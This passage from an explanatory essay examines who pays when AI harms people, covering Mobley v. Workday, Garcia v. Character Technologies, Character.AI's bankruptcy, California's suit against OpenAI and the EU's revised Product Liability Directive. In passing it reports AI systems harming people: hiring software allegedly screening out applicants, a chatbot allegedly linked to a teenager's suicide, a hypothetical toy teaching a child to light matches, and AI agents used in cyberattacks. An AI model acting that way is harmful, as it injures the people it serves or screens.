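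By December 2026, the case had not reached trial. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims under California law survived a challenge in June 2026, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse permission for wider class claims, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

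Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. If Judge Lin accepts this argument, most applicants may never sue, because suing would cost more than one lost job application is worth.

Workday also says that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This fairly challenges the claim that the software caused the rejections, but the comparison is weak without the rates for each group, because most job applications end in rejection or silence.

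### The supplier of a component

The claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia's teenage son died by suicide, and she alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI before his death. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let nearly all the claims proceed. The companies had not shown at that early stage that free-speech protection barred the lawsuit, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

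Under US law, a component's maker can be liable if the component is itself defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. Google argued that Garcia had not alleged that the app contained a Google component or that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court disagreed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had given Character Technologies access to technical infrastructure that the app needed.

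The allegations describe an unusually close relationship between Google and Character.AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* reports that Google had developed the original model, licensed the technology back and hired key engineers. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making "any component part" of the app.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones, so no court decided which side was right. They did not disclose the terms.

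A developer that only sells access to its model faces less legal risk from this ruling than one that helps build the product, so the ruling is relevant to the developers' new consulting ventures. If OpenAI's engineers write the scoring instructions for a client's recruitment tool, OpenAI will find it hard to deny that it participated in the integration.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns harm that occurred before any integrator or client was involved. The state sued on 16 November 2026, after incidents that included the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. In a case like this, the developer is the company closest to the harm, so it cannot blame a customer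 for misusing its model.

### How far the cases have got

Only one of these five cases has produced a final decision that a company must pay:

| Case | Role of the company sued | Stage in early December 2026 | Has a court or tribunal found liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Client | Final order of a small-claims tribunal | Yes |
| Munich ruling on Google | Developer and publisher | Interim injunction, which Google planned in June to appeal | Provisionally |
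| *Mobley v. Workday* | Integrator | Procedural rulings, no trial yet | No |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Developer of the app, and alleged supplier of a component | Settled after a procedural ruling | No |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Developer | Complaint filed | No |

The procedural rulings still have practical effects. A company that fails to get a case dismissed may have to disclose internal documents and face a jury, which gives it a reason to settle. But a settlement leaves the legal question undecided, so the next person injured still doesn't know whether the law supports her claim.

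### When the nearest company cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were one of several causes. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* mentions high development costs and debts of more than $50 million, and Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to weak revenue.

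Character.AI's bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually wait behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, then share what is left with other creditors. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. In early December, Character.AI announced that another buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Even if both deals go through, the money would only roughly match the $50 million minimum figure for the company's debts.

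Injured people generally can't pursue a new owner for harm done before a sale either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have reserved the right to object and want any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Those conditions could protect future users but would not compensate families for past harm.

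A bankruptcy does not normally stop lawsuits against other companies, so a family with a new claim would have a strong reason to sue Google as well. The unresolved question about components could then determine whether the family receives anything. The rejected applicants are safer because the company closest to them is a large employer. If the consultancy went bankrupt, they could still sue the employer, which would then have to bear the loss itself.

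### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, will make several companies in the chain liable at once for some kinds of harm. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

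The directive settles an old dispute by defining software as a product. It excludes only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work
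- loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work

The employer could not use the directive to recover its €2,000,000. Most rejected applicants could not use it either, because they have lost income or an opportunity, which it does not cover. Similarly, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

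#### Who is liable for a talking toy

A talking toy fits the directive better. Suppose a family in Germany buys a new bear like Kumma in 2027, and a child is badly burned after the bear explains how to light a match. The toymaker is liable as the manufacturer, and so is any company that had the bear made or put its own name on it. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or the toymaker's EU representative. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the bears can be liable.

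The model's developer may be liable too. The directive's definition of a component includes software and digital services that the manufacturer connects to its product, so it probably covers a model that runs on a remote server. But the family would have to show that the model was defective and made the bear defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the bear's design or from the toymaker's instructions. As evidence, it could point to other toys that use similar models but don't answer dangerous questions.

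The directive's preamble also excludes pure information, such as the text of an e-book, so the toymaker could argue that the bear's answer is not covered. The family could reply that a toy teaching children to light matches lacks the safety people can expect. Courts have yet to decide when a chatbot's answers count as pure information.

#### Changes after the sale

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. To decide whether a modification is substantial, the directive uses the test in product safety law where one exists. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and make it more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not change.

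An AI system's continuous learning can itself count as a substantial modification, according to DataGuidance. The manufacturer remains liable for such changes if they are within its control. It also can't avoid liability for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update, by arguing that the product was safe when sold.

#### Proof and payment

The rules on evidence partly make up for how little information outsiders have. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to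 rebut each of these presumptions.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If the court awards the child €200,000 and the toymaker is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay all of it if it is liable too. No contract can limit what the child receives. A developer that owes its customer at most €40,000 could therefore owe the child €200,000.

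The companies can still shift the cost among themselves. The developer could recover money from the toymaker under an indemnity, if the toymaker can pay. A larger manufacturer can also agree to waive its right to recover money from a small software company, though the injured person can still sue the small company. If every liable company is insolvent, governments may compensate the victims, but the directive does not oblige them to.

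#### National laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late in passing theirs. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026 and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had only a draft on 4 December, five days before the new rules were due to apply.

People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian family may have to rely on the old rules, under which it is less clear that software is a product. Companies that sell across the EU should follow the new rules in every member state, since they can't control where a product causes harm.

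### Laws on AI as a defence, and proposals for more

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers the developer, the integrator and the client. But it creates no new right to compensation and does not specify which of them pays. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that the integrator was at fault. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

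The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who can't use the EU's product liability rules. It gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

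After the incidents of summer 2026, several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, pointed to gaps in the law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability legislation. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Fines under that Act may deter companies, but the money goes to public budgets, so someone harmed, such as a rejected applicant, would still need another law to get compensation.

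In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents. Making both groups liable would not settle how to divide the cost between them.

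### Whether liability should reach the developer

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a strong case that liability should start with the company that uses the AI. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that AI agents are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company is liable when a human writer it hires makes a false statement, so it should also be liable when software it uses instead makes one. Otherwise, the law would reward companies for using unreliable AI.

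This rule is also convenient for the person harmed. A job applicant knows which employer rejected her but may never learn which model it used. If the employer has to pay, it can choose its suppliers more carefully and recover the cost from them.

The last step is weak because ordinary liability caps leave the employer with most of the cost even when the fault is in the model. If the nearest company is small or bankrupt, the injured person may receive nothing. Holding only deployers liable would often exempt developers in practice, though Schneier doesn't argue that they should be exempt.

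The argument for holding the developer liable is that it can correct a fault once for every product built on its model, and that it is often the company most able to pay. The strongest counterargument is that a developer cannot inspect every toy or recruitment tool built on its model. If it had to pay whenever its model contributed to a harm, claimants would sue it for integrators' mistakes because it has more money.

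Blycha and colleagues raise a related concern about strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents. They warn that if companies can't manage or insure the risk, its size will discourage them from using agents at all. They have an interest in stressing this problem because they are proposing a registration system to solve it, but the concern is still reasonable given the insurance exclusions for AI.

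These objections are much weaker against the EU's rule for components than against making developers liable for everything. Under the EU rule, the developer is liable only if its model is defective, and it has a defence if the product's design caused the defect. The injured person doesn't have to guess which company is at fault before suing, and she may still be compensated if one of the companies goes bankrupt.

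The rule's main weakness is that it covers only a few kinds of damage. If the model itself lowers the scores of applicants with disabilities, they, like the burned child's family, can't see which company caused the harm. EU lawmakers could extend the component rule to discrimination in high-risk systems. The employer would remain liable to each applicant, and the consultancy and the developer would share that liability when their own part was discriminatory. This would raise the price of recruitment tools somewhat, but applicants or the employer now bear most of the cost of such discrimination.
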